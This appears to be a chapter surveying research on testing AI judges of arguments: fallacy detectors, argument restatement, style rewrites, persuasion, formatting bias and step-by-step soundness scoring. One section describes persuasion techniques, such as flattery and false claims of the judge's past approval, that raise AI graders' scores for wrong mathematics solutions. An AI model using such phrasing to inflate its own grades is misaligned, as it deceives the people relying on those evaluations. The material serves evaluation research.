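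Detectors can raise false alarms because they learn to associate certain words with bad reasoning. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) studied a small language model trained on news comments. The test set had 150 fallacious arguments and 150 that Singh labelled valid, mostly from Reddit. About 60 percent of the valid arguments contained phrases such as "therefore" or "experts say", which the detector might mistake for signs of a fallacy. It flagged 96 of the 150 valid arguments, or 64 percent. One of these was simply that studies show exercise is good for the heart and the writer should therefore go to the gym more often.

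Singh then added 703 pairs of arguments to the training data, each pair as alike as possible except that one argument was fallacious. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours, but one concludes that he is probably hungry and the other that he must be a terrible guitar player. A detector can't tell these apart by looking for the word "so". After training on the pairs, the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 150 good arguments, or 26.7 percent, and the share of fallacious arguments it missed fell from 16 to 4.7 percent.

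Larger models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Singh asked two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" The smaller version wrongly flagged 54 percent of the good arguments and the larger one 74 percent. When the prompt instead asked them to choose between "VALID" and "FALLACY" and briefly explained both, the rates fell to 9.3 and 18.7 percent. Neither version missed more than 2 percent of the fallacies with either prompt, so counting only misses would not have revealed the difference.

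Most of the improved detector's warnings would still be false alarms if fallacies were uncommon. If one argument in ten were fallacious, only 28 percent of its warnings would be correct at Singh's error rates, compared with 13 percent before retraining. The error rates might be lower on ordinary text, because Singh chose many of the good arguments to be difficult. But a restatement full of "since" and "therefore" might trigger such a detector by its format alone, so running it on the original as well would be safer.

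Some disagreements about fallacies are about definitions. One of Singh's examples is the argument that Sally must be an atheist because she doesn't believe in God. One annotator called this a false dichotomy because it left out agnostics, while another accepted it. The conclusion follows if "atheist" means someone who lacks a belief in God, but not if it means someone who believes there is no God. Restating the argument with the definition as a premise would have shown the annotators what they disagreed about, which a verdict of "fallacy" or "no fallacy" can't do.

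### Training models to restate arguments

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAR, a system that automates the restatement. A language model first looks for fallacies, then lists the premises and conclusion, including unstated premises. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that no proof uses. A model then compares the result with the original argument. If the list fails either check, the system sends it back for another attempt.

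An earlier system checked only whether a restatement was faithful overall, and it missed many distortions. Ryu and colleagues replaced that check with three. Accuracy requires each premise to match what the author meant, so "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" must not become "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". Completeness requires the restatement to include every premise that the conclusion depends on, and parsimony requires it to leave out premises that the conclusion doesn't need.

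They used GAAR to build Arguinas, a collection of 3,175 arguments with restatements. The arguments came from debate handbooks, the website procon.org, a *New York Times* debate column, an existing collection of persuasive texts, and several language models. The arguments averaged 269 words and about eight premises, and around 41 percent of the premises were unstated. In 297 of the arguments, a model had inserted a fallacy of a chosen type, such as a hasty generalisation. Equivocation was not among the types, so the collection offers little evidence about arguments like the one for the drug.

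Ryu and colleagues measured quality by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of restatements and choose the more faithful one. A human expert agreed with its choices 89.5 percent of the time. GAAR easily beat the earlier system, which won 21.4 percent of comparisons, ignoring ties. But it was nearly level with GPT-5.2, which won 48.8 percent when the researchers simply prompted it and let it reason at length. GAAR also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison may have slightly favoured GAAR if the model rates its own writing more highly.

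All of GAAR's restatements were valid, compared with 80.8 percent of GPT-5.2's. This result is less impressive because GAAR keeps rewriting an argument until the checking program accepts it. A system can easily make an argument valid by changing what it claims, and the earlier system also scored 100 percent on validity while producing much less faithful restatements.

Ryu and colleagues then tested whether learning to restate arguments helps a model with other tasks. They trained small models first on Arguinas and then on seven tasks, including judging the quality of arguments, choosing an argument's missing premise and legal reasoning. These models scored higher on all seven than models trained only on the tasks. The largest gain was in legal reasoning, where the score rose from 47.2 to 58.5 for a four-billion-parameter model and from 54.7 to 62.9 for an eight-billion-parameter model. Training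 on older collections of simpler restatements produced most of that gain too, but helped less reliably on other tasks. Scores for choosing the missing premise rose by 4.2 points for the smaller model but by only one point for the larger.

The trained models may not be better at catching sophistry. Ryu and colleagues left the fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered scores on the later tasks. They suggest that scores fell because most arguments in those tasks are free of fallacies. The models therefore learned from examples with no planted faults, and the tasks mostly did not test whether the models could reject a persuasive argument that had one.

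A smaller evaluation shows how hard it is to measure restatement skill. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories. Models had to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers. But much of the shortfall came from the format, because models lost points for listing too many claims or for splitting a claim into two correct halves. When the researchers tried several formats and kept the best one for each model, five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

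These scores are too uncertain to show how well models restate arguments, because one person built the reference set and the AI grader agreed only moderately with a human. When models had to supply a conclusion, removing the passage containing the argument barely lowered their scores and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these well-known arguments in training, but the models may also have inferred the conclusions from the premises they were given. If the first explanation is right, a model given a flawed version of a familiar argument might write the standard version instead.

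### Restatements that repair the argument

Restating an AI system's argument in its strongest plausible form can spoil a test of the argument it actually gave. Philosophers often restate opponents' arguments this way, following the principle of charity. This makes sense when the question is whether the conclusion is true, because refuting a weak version proves little. But an editor trying to help might add to the drug argument the premise that the trial was large enough to rule out chance. The restated argument would be valid, and a judge who couldn't see the patient numbers might accept it. Even a judge who never misjudges a list of premises would then approve an unsound argument, because the list describes a different argument.

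Ryu and colleagues give a similar example. The original argument is that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that we should therefore allow abortion. GAAR's first stage labelled this a false equivalence. The first restatement included a general principle about any practice that prevents the development of a potential human being. The model that checks faithfulness rejected this as too broad, because it would also apply to abstinence. The second restatement contained only the claim that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. The checking model accepted it.

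The final list is valid and doesn't mention the suspected fallacy. People disagree about whether the original comparison is a good one, but the list at least states it as a premise they can dispute. However, the narrower premise is harder to test. The objection about abstinence was a parallel case that worked because the premise covered practices in general. Narrowing the premise can cause the same problem in the drug argument. Anyone can test "any reduction that halves a risk is unlikely to be due to chance" against the identical pills in different bottles, but "if this treatment halved the risk, its reduction is unlikely to be due to chance" applies to only one treatment, so no other trial can refute it.

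GAAR routinely narrows premises in this way. When an argument isn't deductive, the system adds a premise that, in effect, the conclusion is true if the other premises are. This makes any argument valid, so checking its validity reveals nothing. It can also erase the difference between "probably" and "certainly". In the earlier example of the vandalised cars, the premises show that vandals very probably hit Michael's car. Adding a connecting premise that they did hit it turns a reasonable argument into one with a doubtful premise, and a judge might blame the author for the editor's overstatement.

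A judge who allowed no added premises would reject most ordinary arguments, since about two in five of the premises in Arguinas were unstated. A tester can instead mark each premise as stated or added, quote the sentence behind each stated one, and ask the judge for one verdict with the added premises and another without them. If the argument passes only with a doubtful addition, the judge can see that the editor supplied the support.

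### Restatements by the AI under test

The easiest way to get a restatement is to ask the AI system that wrote the argument. But if the system confused two meanings of "significant" in the argument, it may do so again in the restatement. If asked, it might define a significant reduction as "a real and substantial one". This combines both meanings, so the reader may not notice when a trial showed a substantial difference without showing a real effect. The restatement then looks like a second check on the argument even though it repeats the original mistake.

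It is unclear how often models repeat their own errors when restating their arguments, because neither Ryu and colleagues nor Kierans and colleagues asked models to restate arguments the models had just produced and then checked whether the errors survived. Having a different model or a person restate the argument removes the most direct source of repeated errors, but the restater may still make some of the same errors as the original model. For example, many writers confuse the everyday and statistical meanings of "significant".

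The tester can also hide the conclusion, giving a second judge the patient numbers and the definition from the approval standard and asking what follows. A judge who has not read the AI system's case has little reason to answer that the treatment meets the standard. But the tester has to supply the original figures. If the list of premises already includes the claim that the reduction was significant, the second judge will probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the first.

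## Rewriting the style while keeping the content

In a style-only rewrite, a person or AI model changes an argument's tone, length or polish and tries to keep its content the same. A judge then scores both versions. If the scores differ and the content is the same, the judge was responding to style. The tester doesn't have to know whether the argument is sound, so the method also works on questions without an answer key.

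Rewriting an argument's style while keeping its content tests the judge, whereas asking an AI system an equivalent question, or rewording its own reasoning trace, to see whether its answer changes tests the system that wrote the argument.

### Measuring the shift

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, give a formula for the test, which they apply to AI judges of research ideas. They treat an idea *I* as a pair: its scientific substance *S* and its presentation *T*. A rewrite *p* keeps *S* and replaces *T*, giving a new version *Iₚ*. If *J* is the judge's score and *K* is any background material the judge receives, such as related papers, the shift is

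Δ*ₚ*(*I*, *K*) = *J*(*Iₚ*, *K*) − *J*(*I*, *K*).

Suppose a judge gives the drug-trial argument 5 out of 10 and a more formal version 7, a shift of +2. The judge then gives another argument 8 as written and 6 after the same kind of rewrite, a shift of −2. The average shift is zero, which shows that the judge has no general preference for formal prose. But style moved the score by two points both times, so a tester needs the average size of the shifts, ignoring their sign, as well as the ordinary average.

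Any rewording may change a score a little, and many AI judges give slightly different scores to the same text on different occasions. Ji and colleagues allow for this by including a neutral paraphrase. Their Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a styled version and the score of the paraphrase. If the paraphrase of the drug argument scored 5.5, the formal version would contribute 1.5 points to the index. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but that term cancels out.)

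### Persuasive phrasing

Persuasive language doesn't change whether a mathematical solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, and asked AI judges to score them from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive language to the same solutions and asked the judges to score them again. The seven techniques they used included flattering the judge, appealing for pity, and claiming that an expert had validated the solution or that about 93 percent of people agreed with it. Another, which they call "consistency", was to claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning in the past.

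| Judge | Average score of wrong solutions before persuasion, by benchmark | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.02 to 3.70 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.62 to 3.64 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.88 to 4.40 | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.58 to 3.29 | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The rises and falls are percentages of the original score. For example, the 8 percent rise took GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The consistency technique produced that rise, as well as the largest average rise among the cases where a technique worked.

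Hwang and colleagues tested fourteen judges and concluded that every one was vulnerable. The results for GPT-4o support this conclusion less clearly. Persuasive phrasing raised its scores in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and lowered them in the other 28. The claim that most people agreed with a solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks. The scores still depended on something other than the mathematics, though it may be sensible to mark down an author for irrelevant pleading.

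Combining persuasion techniques had a stronger effect. When a solution both cited the judge's past approval and appealed to its identity as a logical model, Qwen 2.5 14B raised its scores on one benchmark by 10.6 percent. Telling this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion worked against only some techniques. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive claims often appeared in the explanation.

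These shifts are small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. GPT-3.5-turbo scored wrong solutions at about 4 out of 5 even without any attempt at persuasion. Partial credit is fair for a solution with one slip, but a 4 is hard to justify for many of these solutions. The shift doesn't measure this leniency because it raises the scores of both versions. All of these judges are old by current standards, and newer ones may respond differently.

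### Grander language and tidier layout

Ji and colleagues changed the whole presentation of an idea. They drew 600 ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences, and used a DeepSeek model to help produce 15 versions of each. Some were meant to differ only in style, by being longer, more confident or more visionary, or by placing more weight on novelty or practical value. Other versions changed the substance. A "hollow" version lost its supporting detail but kept its persuasive presentation, a "flawed" one gained a logical weakness, and an "enriched" one gained real information.

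Across four general-purpose judges, the Style Bias Index averaged 0.566 points. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, which is partly reasonable because style affects clarity. Feasibility scores moved by 0.702 points, which is harder to defend. The judges scored the version with better substance higher only 50.4 percent of the time. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, they scored the strong idea higher 55.4 percent of the time. Random choice would favor it half the time, although these measures also count ties as failures.

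Small shifts can matter when a judge chooses among many candidates. Restyling the ideas replaced 4.6 percent of the ideas in the judges' top 5 and 15.9 percent of those in their top 30. A research group that funded the top 30 would therefore have chosen some projects because of their wording.

Layout alone can have a large effect on an AI judge's choice. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose markdown minus the share where it chose prose. A judge that chose markdown in 80 of 100 pairs, prose in 10 and a tie in 10 would score 0.70.

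Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Headings and bullet points can make a text easier to read, so some preference for them might be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. Every model except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the models overvalued the formatting.

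Judge models differed in whether they preferred longer answers. When Soumik compared answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, the two Gemini models and Llama tended to prefer the longer one, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A tester therefore can't correct for length by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores. All five models usually rejected an answer that had been cut off before the end.

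### Emotional wording and human readers

Style also affects people. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites and had language models write 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, a mental picture, or loaded words. Three English-speaking readers with some higher education then named any fallacy they found in each argument and rated how convincing the argument was.

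Readers labelled about 91 percent of the originals as fallacious and about 86 percent of the emotional versions. Naming the right kind of fallacy was harder, and the readers' F1 score for this task fell 14.5 percent, from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48.

Loaded words did the most damage for three of the four models that wrote the emotional versions, although they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story or picture usually leaves the original argument intact, whereas loaded words are spread through the argument and make the faulty step harder to find. If they are right, deleting the stories, which are the most visible additions to an emotional argument, would still leave the more harmful loaded words in place.

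The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, and most arguments in the study received the lowest possible rating. Readers were apparently worse at saying what was wrong with the emotional versions, but still weren't persuaded by them. The study used only textbook fallacies, so it can't show whether emotional wording makes readers more suspicious of sound arguments.

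### Putting everything into one plain style

If style sways a judge, a tester can rewrite every text in the same plain style before the judge sees it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tried this on complaints about financial firms, taken from a public US database. An AI judge read each complaint and chose among three remedies: no action (scored 0), a non-monetary action such as correcting a record (1), or a payment (2). Two of the three judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, returned a single choice. The third, Jev, returned a probability for each remedy, from which Priest calculated an average score. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, give 0.5.

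Language models first rewrote each complaint in 36 voices, with instructions to preserve every fact. The voices covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Sociolinguists have used similar designs, called matched guises, since 1960 to study how listeners judge speakers who say the same thing in different ways.

In the main test, which used 1,000 new complaints, versions written in a voice that sounded older, college-educated or higher in status received slightly better remedies. The share of complaints that received a payment differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point. Individual decisions varied more, with two versions of the same complaint receiving different payment decisions 3.8 percent of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 percent from GPT-5-mini. Shifts in opposite directions cancel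 out in group comparisons, as they did in the example of the two arguments, but they still matter to the person whose complaint receives nothing.

Priest also tested whether the judges were sensitive to facts. GPT-4o-mini made two edited copies of each of 200 complaints. One copy added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and the other recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. For each judge, the difference between these two copies was at least 49 times the largest difference between groups of voices.

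For the remedy itself, GPT-4o-mini took the 36 versions of 500 complaints and rewrote each one in a plain, neutral, polite style with events in order. These are the results when GPT-4o-mini was also the judge:

| Measure | As written | In one plain style |
|---|---|---|
| College-educated minus high-school voice | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| High minus low socioeconomic status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Older minus younger voice | 0.014 | 0.007 |
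| Average difference between two versions of one complaint | 0.147 | 0.138 |

The figures are steps on the scale from 0 to 2. The education gap fell by 94 percent and the status gap by 87 percent. The fall in the age gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The gaps in the share of complaints that earned a payment shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. When Priest repeated the comparison with new decisions on 100 complaints, the results were too imprecise to confirm the reductions.

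The judges remained sensitive to the facts after the rewriting. The difference between complaints with strengthened and weakened facts was 99 percent of its earlier size for GPT-4o-mini and 102 percent for Jev. This is good evidence that the plain versions generally preserved important facts. It is weaker evidence for subtle facts, because a documented bank error is hard to overlook. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the edits and the plain versions and was one of the judges, so it may have preserved the kinds of detail it responds to as a judge.

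The same rewriting had a different effect on Jev, which had slightly favoured older and college-educated voices but now favoured younger and less educated ones by nearly as much. Traces of each voice survived, particularly in the vocabulary, and Jev apparently responded to them in the opposite direction from before. A tester who checked the remedy only on GPT-4o-mini would have missed this reversal.

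The plain style also didn't make individual decisions clearly more stable. The average difference between two versions of a complaint hardly changed (last row of the table), and the small drop could be chance. Rewriting 36 versions separately produces 36 differently worded plain texts, so the judge still gets a new paraphrase each time. Priest also tried three standard styles and combined the results. This reduced the average difference between versions by 18 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but averaging any three decisions would produce part of that reduction. With a majority vote across the three styles, two versions still received different decisions about payment 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent originally.

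Rewriting in a plain style can also remove information the judge needs. The rewritten complaints were more formal and less emotional, but distress can indicate that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to notice. Priest therefore recommends keeping the originals for the record and for any human reviewer.

### Errors that remain after the style changes

Priest's results measure consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knows which remedy each complaint deserved. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had correct grades to compare with. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, had experts mark them, and asked AI models to mark them using the same scoring rules. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 37.7 percent of the answers and was at least two points off on 28.7 percent. A second human marker graded 50 of the answers,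 matched the first on 82 percent of them, and was never that far off.

The same AI judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Students write less tidily than language models, so their style might have confused the judges. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that the judge had misjudged by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard format while keeping the students' logic, and had the judge mark them again. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 of the 72 (88.9 percent). Its exact matches rose from none to two.

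Even this modest improvement may overstate the effect of style. Mao and colleagues chose answers that the judge had marked incorrectly, and a judge whose marks vary between attempts would do better on some of them the second time by luck. They also left out answers that the judge had marked correctly, where rewriting might have introduced new errors.

The judge's mistakes suggest why tidying the answers helped so little. Mao and colleagues classified 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's serious disagreements with the experts. In 26, the judge and the experts differed over how serious an error was, often because the judge gave credit for reasoning the student hadn't supplied. In another 20, the experts usually penalised a logical gap more heavily than the judge did. Only the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. Tidying an answer doesn't remove its logical gaps, so a lenient judge can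 still excuse them.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found something similar in a different task. Their judges read logs of an AI agent playing a text-based game and had to name the step where the agent went wrong. In one log, the agent declared a book ready to be placed although an earlier step had recorded that the book wasn't there. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the right step in about 58 percent of logs.

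Xu and Gao had another model paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step, without telling it the step was faulty. If the judges had been relying on telltale wording, their accuracy should have fallen. On the 285 logs in this test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both well within chance. Paraphrasing the preceding step, as a control, lowered accuracy by less than two points.

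Even after paraphrasing, the wording usually identified the faulty step. A simple program that looks only at the words of one step at a time found it in 273 of the 285 paraphrased logs, compared with all of the originals. GPT-4.1's result is also compatible with anything from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.9. But there is no sign that wording explains why these judges failed on about four logs in ten.

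These results are compatible with Priest's. Standardising the style can reduce the advantage one voice has over another, which is worthwhile if a judge has to treat people fairly. But it doesn't give a judge the reasoning needed to notice a missing step in a proof or a contradiction between two parts of a log.

### Flaws that survive and flaws that disappear

The drug-trial argument would pass through a plain rewrite almost untouched:

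> The treatment cut the risk of illness in half. This reduction is significant. A treatment that produces a significant reduction meets the approval standard. This treatment meets it.

The rewritten prose is plainer, but "significant" still changes meaning between the second and third sentences. A judge who missed this in the original will probably miss it again and give both versions the same score.

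A rewrite can also change the content, which makes the shift in the judge's score misleading. An editor trying to be brief might leave out the numbers of patients who fell ill, which are the only evidence that the trial was too small. The judge might then score the argument higher because that evidence is missing. An editor who wanted a more careful tone might write that the treatment "may have halved the risk" and "could meet the standard". This version is a better argument than the original because it claims less.

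Several of the experiments included a check on whether the rewrites had kept their content:

| Rewrites | Who checked | Share that kept the content |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' style-only versions of research ideas | Human annotators, 240 pairs | 92.5% |
| Priest's complaints in 36 voices | Two AI models, 1,440 versions | 96.7% according to one, 88.3% according to the other |
| Xu and Gao's paraphrases | Human reviewers, 60 pairs | 93.3% |
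| Chen and colleagues' emotional versions | Human annotators, 200 versions | 89% |

These rates are good, but many style effects are small enough for the exceptions to matter. Priest therefore removed the versions in which either AI checker found an important change of fact. Among the complaints the checkers examined, GPT-4o-mini made different payment decisions for two versions of the same complaint 5.0 percent of the time. The rate was 4.7 percent among the versions that passed the check, so changes of fact probably explain little of the instability. However, the checkers rarely agreed about which versions had changed the facts. They flagged 98 to 99 percent of the edits Priest deliberately made to strengthen or weaken a complaint, which suggests that they could recognise large changes but had no shared standard for small ones.

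Chen and colleagues dropped one kind of emotional rewriting, vivid descriptive language, because it often broke the original reasoning. Loaded words can cause the same problem. In one of their examples, a model changed "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist". The argument is bad either way, but the rewrite changed the claim, since not everyone who doesn't like K-pop hates it.

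Confidence is the hardest case. Ji and colleagues count a more confident version of an idea as a change of style, and their annotators usually agreed that the substance was the same. But replacing "this method may reduce errors" with "this method will reduce errors" can make a sound argument unsound, because the premises may support only the weaker claim. In that case, a judge is right to give the confident version a lower score, but the formula counts the lower score as style bias.

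Strong results justify strong claims, so strong wording isn't always a fault. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, try to separate wording from results by comparing an abstract with others based on the same results. They gave a language model a research paper's methods and results and had it write 30 abstracts in different personas, from cautious to visionary. Another model compared the real abstract with each of these and chose the one that made stronger claims. A statistical model then turned the choices into scores by assigning each writer a strength π and assuming that writer A beats writer B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). A writer three times as strong as another should therefore win three comparisons out of four.

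Qiu and colleagues found that, among 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, those with more visionary abstracts tended to attract more citations and media attention, even after accounting for the peer reviewers' evaluations. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the attention, but the method suggests a way to use rewrites to check an AI system's argument. A tester could give several writers the patient numbers from the drug trial and ask each for a summary. If the AI system's version claimed more than nearly all the others, the tester would have a reason to look for overconfidence. The comparison would not reveal the system's confusion about "significant" if the writers shared it.

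### Judges that are steady and wrong

A judge can get a low Style Bias Index by giving every idea about the same score, so a low index isn't necessarily a good result. Ji and colleagues tested OpenReviewer, a language model trained to review scientific papers. When it also received a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, its index was only 0.078, but it never scored the version with better substance above the one with worse substance.

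Among the general-purpose judges, being less affected by style also did not mean judging substance better. Without any background papers, Qwen3.5-27B had an index of 0.308 and preferred the better substance 51 percent of the time. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B was affected far more by style, with an index of 0.780, but preferred the better substance 86 percent of the time. A tester who chose between them by the index alone would have picked the worse judge of substance.

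Ji and colleagues therefore tried to improve both qualities at once. They trained a small model to identify a text's style and tell the judge what to disregard, leaving the text unchanged. Across the four general-purpose judges, the index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, but the share of comparisons in which the judges chose the text with better substance rose from 50.4 to 75.9 percent. Asking the judges to think about style before scoring achieved much less, with an index of 0.581 and a share of 55.1 percent.

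A judge can be accurate and unaffected by paraphrasing while still relying on an irrelevant cue. Xu and Gao trained two small models to find the faulty step in the game logs, and both reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy. Paraphrasing the faulty step didn't reduce their accuracy. But in all but one of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, an unintended result of how the benchmark's designers had inserted the errors. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. The paraphrase test hadn't revealed the problem because the trained models were relying on where the reasoning ended, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

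## Checking an argument one step at a time

A judge who reads an argument from start to finish may be impressed by it without clearly understanding how it works. In step-by-step checking, the tester splits the argument into separate claims, lists the earlier claims that each one relies on, and asks a judge whether that claim follows from those earlier claims alone. A restatement of the argument as premises and a conclusion is a good starting point because it already separates the claims.

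You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, illustrate the method with a problem that gives the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. Suppose an AI system reasons as follows:

1. *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5
2. So 5*x* = 9*x* − 20
3. So *x* = 5

Line 1 miscopies the problem. Line 2 gets the multiplication wrong, because 3 × 7 is 21. Line 3 follows from line 2 but is still wrong, since the answer is 14. The paper calls this last kind of mistake a propagated error. A judge who assumes line 2 is correct will accept line 3, but has no reason to accept it after rejecting line 2.

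### Scoring each step

The same paper describes an algorithm called ARES, which prevents doubtful steps from supporting later ones. It starts with base claims, which the tester takes as given, and the steps that the AI system derived from them. An entailment model, usually a language model, estimates how likely a set of claims is to support another claim. For example, if a woman puts on running shoes and stretches on the pavement at sunset, the model might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run.

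The score for step *k* is

τ*ₖ* = Σ*α* *E*(*C*(*α*), *Cₙ₊ₖ*) · Pr[*α*].

In this formula, *n* is the number of base claims, *Cₙ₊ₖ* is the step being checked, *C*(*α*) is one possible selection of the claims before it, and *E* is the entailment model's estimate that this selection supports the step. The formula averages *E* over all possible selections, weighting each by its probability Pr[*α*]. ARES builds each selection in order and includes a step with a probability equal to the support it gets from the claims already selected, so a badly supported step is rarely included when the next one is checked.

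For the drug-trial argument, the base claims could be the patient numbers and the rule that a treatment meets the standard if its reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. With some invented estimates from the entailment model, the scores would be:

| Step | Estimated support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The illness rate was half as high in the treated group | 1 | 1 |
| 2. That reduction is unlikely to be due to chance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
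| 3. The treatment meets the standard | 1 with step 2, 0.05 without it | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 |

A judge who took step 2 for granted would have given step 3 a score of 1.

The number of possible selections doubles with each earlier claim, so 20 earlier claims allow more than a million. ARES therefore goes through the argument many times, selecting claims at random according to their support, and averages the results. For an argument with *m* steps, ln(2*m*/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to bring every score within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten steps, 265 runs give at least a 90 percent chance that all scores are within 0.1 of their exact values.

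This guarantee covers only the error from random sampling. If the entailment model confuses the two meanings of "significant" and gives step 2 a support of 0.9, step 3 will score about 0.905, and extra runs will only measure that wrong score more precisely. The paper acknowledges that ARES can improve only on entailment models that already judge support correctly. ARES also can't find a mistake inside a single claim, so the result depends on how finely someone has split the argument. Because ARES takes the base claims as given, invented statistics among them will pass.

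### Step-by-step checks against whole-text judges

The researchers compared ARES with a judge that read the whole chain of reasoning and marked every step at once. They also tried a simpler method, which judged each step separately but assumed all the earlier ones were true. The table gives the results as macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps), with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

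| Test set | ARES | Whole text at once | One step at a time, trusting earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematical reasoning) | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of reasoning) | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic puzzles) | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 |

On DeltaBench, the simpler method did almost as well as ARES, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking at steps separately. On PRMBench, the whole-text judge did as well as ARES, although the paper's text says ARES did best. With a smaller judge model, Qwen3-4B, the whole-text judge did better than ARES on PRMBench and about as well on DeltaBench.

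ARES had a clear advantage on the two sets that the researchers built. They removed a rule or an ingredient so that one bad step would invalidate later ones. In one logic puzzle, the reasoning used a nonexistent rule to get from "AZ" to "SG" and then a real rule to get from "SG" to "C6". The whole-text judge flagged the first step but passed the second. ARES gave both a score of 0. Its F1 stayed at 0.89 or higher on puzzles with up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. This is good evidence that discarding bad steps helps when errors spread. Discarding them matters less in the two more natural sets, where errors spread less often and annotators did not always mark the later steps as wrong.

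### Planted and annotated errors

To measure how well a judge finds bad steps, a tester needs arguments with known errors. The tester can plant an error in a correct argument. They then know where the error is and can choose how serious to make it, but planted errors may not resemble the ones AI systems make. Alternatively, experts can mark the errors in arguments that AI systems have written. These errors are real, but the marking is expensive, and experts sometimes disagree.

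A judge can reject a bad argument without finding the flaw. Suppose a judge rejects 100 ten-step proofs, each with one flawed step, and names a step at random as the reason each time. The judge will have identified only about ten of the flaws. Adding sound proofs to the test would expose a judge who rejects everything, but not one who has learned to recognise wrong final answers.

The stricter standard matters because authors respond to objections. A reviewer might reject the drug argument because it doesn't give the patients' ages. Rejecting it is right, but the AI system could then add the ages and win approval without fixing the equivocation. In the game logs described earlier, AI judges often named the wrong step.

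### AI graders and olympiad proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started with a correct solution and a marking scheme, picked a target mark from 0 to 7, and damaged the parts worth the points to be deducted. Two experts then checked the marks independently.

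The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three marks counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58 percent of the solutions and were within one mark on 85 percent.

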